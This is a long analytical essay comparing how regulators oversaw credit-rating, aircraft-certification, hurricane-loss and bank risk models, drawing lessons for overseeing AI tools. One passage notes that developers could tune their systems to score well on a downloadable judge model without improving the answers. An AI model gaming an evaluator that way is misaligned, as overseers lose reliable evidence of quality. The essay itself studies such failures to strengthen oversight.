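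The original mistake was innocent, and someone found it within months because another firm had built a separate model that gave different results. Identifiable people then decided to hide the mistake, and investigators could later read their emails. An overseer could also discover a wrong setting in its AI tool by comparing results, but only if someone else runs a tool that doesn't share the setting.

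### Software that issuers could run

The rating agencies' models were open by the standards of most regulatory models, and this transparency was supposed to keep the agencies honest. The agencies gave banks free copies of their CDO software, and anyone could download Fitch's as a spreadsheet. A bank therefore often knew the model's result before it asked for a rating, and could change the pool or the tranche sizes until the deal passed.

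Suppose the software treats all bonds with the same rating as equally likely to default. A bank choosing between two of them can pick the one with the higher yield, which investors consider riskier, without shrinking the AAA tranche. The bank has followed every rule, but the pool is worse than the model's result suggests. Some banks probably designed deals this way. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) cautiously report signs that banks targeted Moody's model more often than S&P's.

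Griffin and colleagues still want more disclosure, especially of adjustments made outside the models. That seems right, because investors could not see those adjustments at all. But publishing the rating software helps issuers more than investors when issuers can design their securities after seeing it.

AI developers could exploit an overseer's judge model in much the same way. If the judge is an open-weight model, a developer can download it and adjust its own system's answers until they score well, without making the answers any better.

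### Why a second AAA rating added so little

Investors valued a second rating. Griffin and colleagues looked at 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA tranches rated by only one of the two biggest agencies, Moody's and S&P, paid about 0.05 percentage points more interest. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value.

Yet the CDOs with two ratings did worse. The odds that a CDO would meet a default condition in its contract were about 70% lower if only one of the two agencies had rated it. That group made up only 11% of the CDOs, so it may have been unusual, but there is no sign that the second rating made investors safer.

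Shared methods are part of the explanation. All three agencies' CDO toolkits used versions of the same statistical technique, according to Coval and colleagues, and none of the agencies had much data on past subprime lending to put into it. If house prices fell nationwide, all three were likely to be wrong at the same time.

The agencies' assumptions differed more than their ratings did. Griffin and colleagues had detailed data on 716 CDOs that Moody's was still rating with an older technique. For the same CDO, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average and their default correlations by 57%. These differences should have produced AAA tranches of noticeably different sizes.

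The ratings matched because each agency adjusted its result towards its rival's. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically added 7% to its own figure. Moody's also adjusted its figure, by about half as much. These numbers are approximate because the researchers rebuilt Moody's results from its published method. Later downgrades support their interpretation, though, because the agency that initially saw more risk in a pool also downgraded it further.

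The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was likely to say. Each agency faced a real threat of losing deals. In one S&P email from May 2006, an exhibit collected by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the sender passed on a warning that new criteria could put S&P's ratings five notches below Moody's and end S&P's home-loan business.

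So the agencies' disagreement contained useful information, and they removed it before investors saw the ratings. An overseer who runs two AI tools on the same material can preserve this information by recording both results before anyone reconciles them, though that won't reveal mistakes that both tools make.

### What Congress changed, and where ratings remain

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Federal Reserve alone had 46 references to remove, according to GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References*. The SEC was still removing them in June 2023, when it replaced ratings in a rule on securities offerings with a standard that also relies on models, in this case of credit risk. Lizarraga (2023), one of its commissioners, said that the design should minimise manipulation.

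The Act also required rating agencies to have effective internal controls and their boards to oversee them. It ended an exemption that had protected the agencies from liability for errors in securities registration documents. GlobalCapital's *Republicans Move To Reinstate Credit-Rater Liability Exemption* reported that House Republicans then tried to restore the exemption.

White would rather remove ratings from the rules than regulate the agencies more closely, because smaller advisers could then compete with the agencies. The evidence on Moody's and S&P is a reason for caution, since competition for issuers' fees helped inflate their ratings. Competition might work better if investors paid the fees.

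State insurance regulators, whom the federal ban doesn't cover, still use ratings. They work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). After the crisis, NAIC replaced ratings of mortgage securities with its own modelling but kept using ratings for other assets, according to its *Rating Agencies* (2024). An agency needs only its SEC registration to qualify, and NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) says regulators are relying on the agencies "with no oversight".

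Since 1 January 2026 these regulators have had more power to challenge individual ratings, and they also plan to start vetting the agencies, according to Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings*. To challenge a rating, NAIC's analysts ask insurers for information on the security and make their own assessment. They can ask for the rating's removal only if their assessment differs from it by at least three notches, and a group of state regulators then decides. This threshold is high enough that much of the coding error at Moody's, which shifted ratings by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, could have passed.

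## Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX

At Moody's, investigators could name the people who kept quiet about the coding error, although the SEC brought no fraud case. Aircraft certification should provide more accountability, because named engineers sign for each part of a design. The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of that system. Two of the planes crashed fatally, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both, software that Boeing had assessed as acceptably safe kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings.

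### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that its design meets the safety rules. US law lets the agency delegate this work to qualified private individuals. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, it delegates to a unit inside the manufacturer, in this case Boeing. Boeing employs the unit's members, but they act for the FAA when they approve a document. The FAA can retain any item it wants to judge itself.

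The most technical account of how this worked is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of them were engineers, covering five Boeing aircraft programmes. At first the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. It handed over more as the work went on, including safety documents on the software that later failed.

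The reviewers thought the FAA had too few experienced people to oversee delegation, and they found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Delegates had to try to settle questions inside the unit before taking them to the FAA, and they had to file a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general had documented cases of Boeing managers pushing for approval "without sufficient time to perform a review".

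### How Boeing rated the hazard

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and without MCAS it might not have met the rules on how the controls must feel in a tight turn at high speed. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one.

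A safety assessment lists the ways a function can fail and rates the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. A hazardous failure must happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. A catastrophic one must be rarer and must not result from a single fault.

Boeing rated the worst MCAS failure as hazardous. To show that it was rare enough, Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by the chance that the plane would be in the part of its flight range where the failure was most dangerous, which it took to be 1 in 1,000:

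P(system fails) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA guidance behind the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers did not normally use it in this calculation. Without that figure, the system would have needed to be a thousand times more reliable to pass.

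Because the rating was below catastrophic, Boeing could also rely on a single sensor, according to the inspector general's findings as reported by the aviation news service AIN (2020). Boeing's internal analysis of combined failures covered only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor is dead and the other gives wrong readings. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it did not update the analysis afterwards. Nobody analyzed the less severe and more likely case of one sensor giving wrong readings, which occurred in both crashes.

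The certification rules made this easier to miss. The 737 MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and for such planes the Changed Product Rule requires a fresh assessment only of what has changed and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS.

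### Four seconds to react

The hazard rating also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a false activation within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would have moved 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four seconds to FAA guidance that test pilots should wait three seconds after recognising a fault before responding. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The three-second figure also dates to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The review found no research that supported it, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time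 only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing did not have to justify its own.

Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew about this and did not report it to the agency.

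An overseer who uses an AI tool often makes a similar assumption, that an official will notice the tool's mistakes in time. This assumption needs to be tested with ordinary officials on an ordinary day. A trial in which the staff know that errors have been planted would repeat the problem with the test pilots.

### A new version with an old assessment

In 2016, flight tests showed that the 737 MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

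The new limit made the four-second assumption more important, because a quick pilot response became the main protection. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds and stopped by itself before the pilot was expected to act, so a slow response would have mattered little. Under the new limit, it could run for more than nine seconds.

MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the plane to balance each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

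Boeing did not update the safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds. The assessment covered Revision C of the software's requirements, under which the software worked only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed version therefore needed no new assessment. An overseer could make the same mistake with a language model by testing one version and assuming that the results hold for the next.

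### What the FAA knew

The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reconstructed the certification in a timeline (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to Bloomberg's account of the timeline, carried by Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing briefed the FAA on the plane in May 2012 with 482 slides, in which two lines of text mentioned the MCAS software. Boeing described the software as a minor modification to an existing system.

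Boeing seems to have chosen this description deliberately. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, later sent the inspector general a Boeing document about a briefing for the European regulator. In it, Boeing told staff to keep the briefing consistent with the idea that "MCAS is an addition to Speed Trim", the existing system. If MCAS was only an addition, regulators had less reason to examine it or require extra pilot training.

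When Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful in 2016, it submitted no documents to the FAA about the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change because they were flying the plane, but key certification engineers did not, nor did the official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals.

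Boeing's formal risk assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, AIN reported, and the agency certified the plane in March 2017. The assessments arrived too late to influence the design. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard ratings, while the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. According to Gates, the submitted assessment left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

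The FAA was also at fault for choosing not to do its own review of MCAS. It had first reserved the right to do one, then handed final approval back to Boeing. Its certification engineers did not study the software in detail until after the Lion Air crash. They then concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's assessment "would not have been able to fully understand how MCAS worked". Their report was still with FAA managers when the second plane crashed, and the agency never finished it.

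Reading the documents earlier would not have been enough, although an engineer who couldn't follow them might have asked Boeing to explain. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The House committee's staff described a plan to downplay MCAS, while the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Both accounts can be right, because the process relied on the manufacturer to point out which changes were significant. Boeing could therefore comply with it and still leave the FAA badly informed.

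### Who signed and who stood trial

The House committee found that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He told its investigators he had not known that the software relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. Forkner dealt with the FAA on pilot training and had asked it to leave MCAS out of the manuals. He did not design MCAS or rate its hazards. In late 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors argued that he then hid what he had learned. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

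The word "unknowingly" was a problem for the prosecution because it suggests that Forkner believed what he said when he first described MCAS to the FAA. He was responsible for informing the regulator, but he did not know the most important fact himself and apparently learned it by accident.

The case against the company lasted longer. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, and prosecutors agreed to suspend it in return for payments of about $2.5 billion, most of which went to airlines. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the government asked him to dismiss the case. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge did so that November, although he disagreed with the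 decision. The dismissal left Boeing without a criminal conviction over the crashes.

Families have had more success in the civil courts. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The company pays the award, and none of the people who approved MCAS has had to answer for it in criminal court.

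### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and the Act forbids their managers to interfere with that work. Before the agency delegates the review of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond.

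The FAA had become stricter by then. It kept the decisions on the redesigned MCAS for itself when it cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, as HSToday reported. In its review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues to resolve.

Even in this closely watched process, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were supposed to replace the unsupported four-second assumption with evidence.

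The evidence on the Act's effect is mixed. The Act required an outside panel to examine delegation. The panel's report, the FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates but did not remove them, because managers could still affect delegates' pay. As of October 2024, the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's wider system for managing safety worked.

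The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists only two as still open. One of those is to update the Changed Product Rule, which kept the sensors out of the assessment. A manufacturer that adds software to an old design may therefore still be able to leave the old parts that the software depends on out of its safety assessment.

### What the signatures secured

Outsiders could reconstruct the failure because Boeing had written down its assumptions and numbered its versions. During the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which lasted about five months, they could establish which revision Boeing had analysed, where the four seconds came from and which calculation used the 1 in 1,000. Many AI oversight tools would leave a poorer record unless someone deliberately kept the tool's version, instructions and outputs.

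The signatures were less useful as protection, because they showed who had approved a document but not whether that person understood the system. Nobody had looked at the whole system, because Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete function and its description was spread across several documents. The delegates, the chief engineer and the FAA official who dealt with the manuals each gave an approval and could reasonably assume that someone else had looked at the whole.

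Boeing's assessment weakens the claim that accountable people built the older regulatory models. Many people were named on it, but responsibility was already divided in much the way that critics fear with AI tools. A signature would have protected passengers better if the signer had been required to see the final version, including its assumptions, and could have rejected it without risking their pay.

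## Florida's inspection of private hurricane models

Private companies build most of Florida's hurricane models, and insurers use them to justify their prices. A state commission inspects each model before insurers use it. This is probably the best example of officials properly examining the workings of models that an industry supplied. The experts who vouch for a model must sign again whenever its developer revises it. A similar rule would have required someone at Boeing to sign for the version of MCAS that flew.

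### From simulated storms to an insurance price

A hurricane model estimates how much insurers will pay for hurricane damage in an average year. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), the rulebook for these models, describes their main parts. The software first simulates hurricanes over a very long series of years. It gives each storm a track, a central pressure, a size and a forward speed, drawn at random from probability distributions based on past hurricanes.

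The software then calculates the wind speed at each house. Wind is slower near the ground than higher up, so the software scales the speeds down. In one of the commission's examples, the surface wind is 84% of the wind aloft at the distance from the storm's centre where winds are strongest, and 74% at three times that distance.

The next part converts wind speed into damage, as a share of the building's value. This depends on details such as the shape of the roof, the size of the nails in it and whether metal straps tie it to the walls. Finally, the software applies the deductible and limits of the insurance policy. The average annual loss is

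total insured loss over all simulated years ÷ number of simulated years

Here is an invented example for a house insured for $300,000, ignoring the deductible:

| Damage in the year | Years out of 10,000 | Loss in each such year | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of value | 300 | $6,000 | $1.8 million |
| 20% of value | 50 | $60,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total destruction | 5 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |

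The losses total $6.3 million, so the average annual loss is $630, or $2.10 for every $1,000 insured. The 55 worst years account for 71% of the total. Yet there is about a 90% chance that an insurer's twenty years of real claims for this house would include no year that bad.

### Why Florida needed private models

After Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricanes Andrew and Iniki in 1992, insurers discovered that their earlier estimates of possible losses had been seriously inadequate, according to *Catastrophe Models*, a presentation to actuaries (Simons, 2012). Simons also concluded that claims data were not a credible basis for pricing such rare events. Private firms already had an alternative, since a Boston company now part of Verisk had started the catastrophe modelling industry in 1987, according to Insurance Journal.

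Florida requires home insurance rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate. Officials could not easily judge whether rates met this standard when an insurer's figures came from software they had never seen. In 1995 the state created the commission, partly to settle disagreements among actuaries. The Florida Legislature's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) requires an insurer to use an accepted model to estimate hurricane losses when it files its rates, and forbids it to adjust the results. A similar ban would have stopped the rating agencies from enlarging AAA tranches beyond what their own models supported.

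### Thirty-eight standards and the tests behind them

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computer. A company that wants approval must explain in a public document how its model meets each standard and report the model's results in a long set of forms.

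Some forms test whether a model's results respond sensibly when its inputs change. For example, a company with a new model must run 100 combinations of storm characteristics for each of three hurricane strengths, and calculate the damage to the same $100,000 house at 682 places in southern Florida. Another form compares weak and strong houses. A wooden house from 1980 without roof straps should have higher losses than one from 2007 with straps and protected windows. Officials can check which loss is higher without knowing the correct loss for either house.

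Other forms compare the model's results with real insurance claims. Under the 2025 standards, these comparisons cover five hurricanes, from Irma in 2017 to Milton in 2024.

### Inspectors at the company's offices

The commission then sends its Professional Team, a group of outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. The state pays them and screens them for conflicts of interest. Their 2025 review of Verisk's model took four days in March and one in April, according to the commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025).

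The inspectors can read the code and data, and the person responsible for each component, or a stand-in, must be available to explain it. They also watch the model run. The commission says a company could otherwise recalibrate its model just to produce desirable results. This protection is useful, although the company knows most of the tests in advance.

The inspectors may see trade secrets but cannot take them away. They write their notes in a workbook, and the company removes any pages that contain secrets. State staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope until the commission discusses them in a closed meeting. At that meeting the company hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room. State law requires a recording of the meeting. The commission must vote in public, and a model needs a majority on every standard.

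The inspections have consequences. In 2007 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, withdrew a model that forecast hurricanes over the next five years. Claims Journal (2007) reported that the commission's representatives had concluded that the model did not meet some of the standards. In 2023 the inspectors had to visit Karen Clark & Company a second time to resolve open items, according to the commission's *KCC Professional Team Report* (2023).

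But the team only checks whether a model meets the standards, while the 12-member commission judges whether the model is appropriate. In November 2025, five of the commission's seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The remaining members would probably have had to rely heavily on the team's findings in those fields.

### Signatures for a numbered version

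Each company must have qualified experts certify its submission. The experts sign a separate form for each of the six groups of standards and a seventh for editorial checks. The expert on building damage must be an engineer licensed in Florida. The experts state that the model meets the standards in their group, that the supporting documents are accurate and unbiased, and that nobody has improperly influenced their opinion. They must sign again after any change to the model or revision of the original submission.

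The signers are the company's own employees or consultants, so their independence is limited. But they have to expect questions from an outside expert in the same field, which Boeing's delegates often did not. The inspectors also check the paperwork closely. In 2023 they noticed that one certification form for Florida's own public hurricane model was unsigned and undated, according to the commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2023).

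Each acceptance covers one numbered version of a model on a named software platform. In June 2025 Moody's asked for permission to run version 25.0, build 2450, on an updated platform, and the commission (2025) replied six days later. Votes in the current round are due in mid-2027, and models that pass will lose their acceptance in November 2029 unless the commission approves them again.

If a company discovers that its customers are using something different from the accepted version, it must report this immediately. The consequences depend on how much the results differ:

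| Effect of the difference | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| No change in expected losses | The company documents the difference |
| Changes of up to 1% in any ZIP code | The company has 14 days to correct the model, and the commission reviews it |
| A change of more than 1% in any ZIP code | The commission suspends acceptance at once and withdraws it if the company cannot correct the model within 60 days |

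The commission has similar limits for changes in the size of very large losses. Companies do report problems. For example, the commission (2023) recorded that Verisk told it about discrepancies in June 2023 and that the inspectors carried out an extra review that November.

Without a rule about versions, a new version of a model could substantially change an insurer's rates even if the houses it insures and the weather stayed the same. When RMS released version 11 of its hurricane model in 2011, projected losses rose inland in Florida and elsewhere, and fell slightly on the coast.

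### Accepted models that disagree

Inspection has not made the models agree. In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, Weinkle and Pielke (2017) compared five models' estimates of the loss that Florida has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. Together, the models' 95% confidence ranges ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. This spread includes the uncertainty within each model as well as the disagreement between them, but it is still very wide for a figure that helps to set prices. Weinkle and Pielke criticise policymakers for talking as if science could supply one true measure of the risk.

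The models consider much the same factors but treat them differently. In *A Comparison of Hurricane Loss Models*, Cole, Macpherson and McCullough (2010) found that estimates of average annual losses varied considerably between models, even for individual properties. They also noted that Florida insurers could use only one model for their rates. An insurer that wanted to charge more could therefore look for the accepted model that estimated the highest losses for the houses it insured, much as banks looked for generous credit ratings.

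The disagreement also seems to cost homeowners money. In *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, Heitfield (2026) compared seven approved models across ZIP codes and over time. He found that premiums tended to be higher where the models disagreed more, after controlling for other differences between places.

I would still rather have several models that disagree than one official estimate.

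Officials can at least see from the spread in the models' estimates how uncertain the largest losses are. Agreement among the models would be less reassuring than it looked, because the companies all start from much the same record of past storms.

### Recent hurricanes

Moody's RMS (2023) says its model's estimates of industry losses were within 10% for the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020. This claim comes from the seller, and a company can adjust its model after a storm to match the losses. A fairer test would compare actual losses with estimates from a version the company finished before the storm. There seems to be no independent public test of this kind for Ian, Helene or Milton.

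Even a fair test on one storm has limits. Hurricane Milton's winds were as strong on its left side as on its right, which is unusual, and labour costs in parts of Florida rose by more than 6% between September and mid-October 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024). A model could misestimate the loss from such a storm and still be right about the average loss over many years.

Independent evidence is better for flood models, which the commission reviews separately. *Validation and comparison of U.S. loss estimates from catastrophe flood models* compared seven of them with past claims from the federal flood insurance programme. Three that the programme uses for pricing came within about 4% of those claims, perhaps partly because their developers knew the claims well. Karen Clark & Company's model substantially underestimated losses in Florida. Insurance Journal reported that the company's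 flood model was the only one the commission had accepted until November 2024.

Acceptance does not guarantee that a model is accurate in the ordinary sense. The commission states this in its rulebook, where "accurate" means that a model meets the standards, not that it conforms exactly to known facts. That definition is understandable for events that may happen once a century, but a homeowner who hears that the state has found a model accurate would probably expect more.

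### Secrecy, cost and the public model

Outsiders cannot see everything that the inspectors see. The Florida Senate defended this by arguing that a competitor could copy a fully published model, making it worthless to the company that built it. That probably overstates the loss, since customers also pay for updates and support, but companies had refused to reveal their secrets in public meetings.

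One of the most useful tests compares each model with claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer. Companies must run this test, but they may treat the results as a trade secret too. They must publish comparisons with other insurers' claims, but those claims can differ from model to model. Publishing the Citizens results would let outsiders compare every model on the same claims.

Florida also responded to secrecy by building its own model. The legislature commissioned it in 2001 during a controversy over the private models, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Public Hurricane Model Online* (2006). Florida International University runs it, and insurers must supply claims data on request. It goes through the same inspection as the private models, so officials can compare an insurer's figures with the public model's. The inspection requires a lot of work from the university, whose 2023 submission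 ran to at least 566 pages.

Critics have also blamed private models for higher premiums. In *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model*, St. John reported doubts about the short-term, five-year forecasts that RMS introduced after Hurricane Katrina. Karen Clark, the founder of a rival company, said that RMS had oversold software without enough scientific support and that insurers had treated its results as fact. She had a commercial interest in saying so, but the commission's reviewers had also objected to the five-year model.

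A model that Florida has not accepted can still raise a homeowner's bill through reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Reinsurers can use any model they like, and *Fla. Stat. 627.062*, the state's rate law, includes the cost of reinsurance among the factors that can justify a rate.

### What the inspection depends on

The commission can inspect these models so thoroughly partly because they are used for one task, estimating hurricane losses on Florida homes. It can therefore choose the storms, houses and policies for its tests in advance. Language models are used for many different tasks, and a good result on bond prospectuses may reveal little about how a model would handle an aircraft safety assessment.

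The models' results are also numbers, so versions are easy to compare. A 1% limit makes sense for expected losses in a ZIP code, but a written finding has no obvious equivalent, since changing "may" to "must" could matter more than rewriting a page. Few rules for written findings are as simple as the one that a stronger roof should reduce the damage.

Confidential visits and approval of a numbered version depend less on this narrow purpose, so they may be easier to apply to AI tools. Certification by discipline would be harder to apply. A meteorologist can check a hurricane model's wind calculations without understanding insurance deductibles, because different parts of the software handle them. Training does not divide a language model into parts like these, so a banking expert would have no banking component to certify.

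The difference may become less clear as modelling companies use more AI. In October 2025 the commission added two standards on AI use, which first apply in the current round. Companies must document how they use AI in their hurricane models, set rules for using language models to write code, and say who is responsible for overseeing that work.

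## US guidance on model risk, 2011 to 2026

Unlike Florida's inspectors, who review a handful of hurricane models built for the same purpose, bank supervisors can face well over a hundred quantitative models with different uses at a single large bank. No supervisor has enough experts to examine each one in detail, so American regulators issued guidance, in effect from April 2011 to April 2026, on how banks should check their own models. The guidance covered almost any kind of quantitative model, which makes it a good test of whether the old validation methods would work on an AI oversight tool.

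### The 2011 definition and "effective challenge"

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), JPMorgan's regulator, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

The two regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was quantitative. A scorecard that turned a loan officer's impressions into a default probability was therefore a model, but a written opinion on the same borrower was not. In a footnote, the regulators asked banks to control qualitative methods like the written opinion rigorously too.

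Model risk, the chance of harm from relying on a model, has two main sources. One is error in the model itself, which can come from bad data, poor theory or a coding mistake like the one at Moody's. The other is misuse of a sound model, especially outside the conditions it was designed for. Boeing made a similar mistake with its 1 in 1,000 figure.

The main remedy was "effective challenge", which means objective, well-informed people criticise a model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has the wrong incentives. A junior analyst may find a serious flaw but lack the influence to stop anyone from using the model.

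The regulators did not expect a model's users to provide enough challenge, because people rarely question a result that benefits them.

### Three parts of validation

Validators had to be at least somewhat independent of a model's development and use. Developers could do some of the validation work, but an independent party had to review it critically. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

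To assess conceptual soundness, validators read the documentation and ask why the developers chose the variables and data they did, and whether published research supports those choices. They also do sensitivity analysis, for example by raising the unemployment rate by half a percentage point and checking that predicted defaults rise by a plausible amount. If predicted defaults triple, the risk model is probably unstable. Validators also test extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

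Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the risk model. Only approved people may change the code, and the bank logs every change. It also records overrides, when staff reject the model's result. If staff often override the model and are usually right, the model needs rebuilding. Benchmarking compares the model's results with those of another model or with outside data. The regulators warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort", as matching AAA ratings had given investors.

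Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened later. Back-testing, its best-known form, does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators recommended several tests because some check whether a model ranks borrowers correctly and others check whether its overall estimates are right. German banks' approved risk models would have passed the ranking tests but failed the tests of overall estimates.

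Banks had to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change before using it.

### Models whose code the bank could not see

Banks also bought models from outside suppliers, who often kept the code secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to validate these products by the same principles as their own models. The supplier had to provide test results, evidence of how it had developed the product, and a clear account of the product's limitations.

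If the bank could not see the code, it could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also had to compare the product's results with its own outcomes, because a model that worked for the supplier's other customers might not suit the bank's borrowers. It needed a plan and enough in-house knowledge to cope if the supplier withdrew the product.

American regulators accepted opaque models long before language models became common, but they expected buyers to make up for the missing information with more testing.

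### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the older documents it replaced, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

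| | 2011 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general, including those based on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
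| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Bought-in models | Evidence from the supplier, testing by the bank and a back-up plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring, with no mention of a back-up plan |
| A bank that ignores the guidance | Should bring its practices into line | Faces no supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

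The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called this a move towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. Examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. But they can no longer criticise a bank just because a model hasn't been independently validated, so they may have to wait until they can point to a larger problem.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. Banks must use their own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for everything it doesn't cover. As Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, banks still have to deal with the risks.

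The agencies had some reason for caution. Two weeks later, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said that AI tools were evolving rapidly "much earlier than many expected". A detailed rulebook might have gone out of date within months. But the 2011 guidance was mostly a list of questions that still apply when the technology changes, such as who checked the model and how its predictions turned out.

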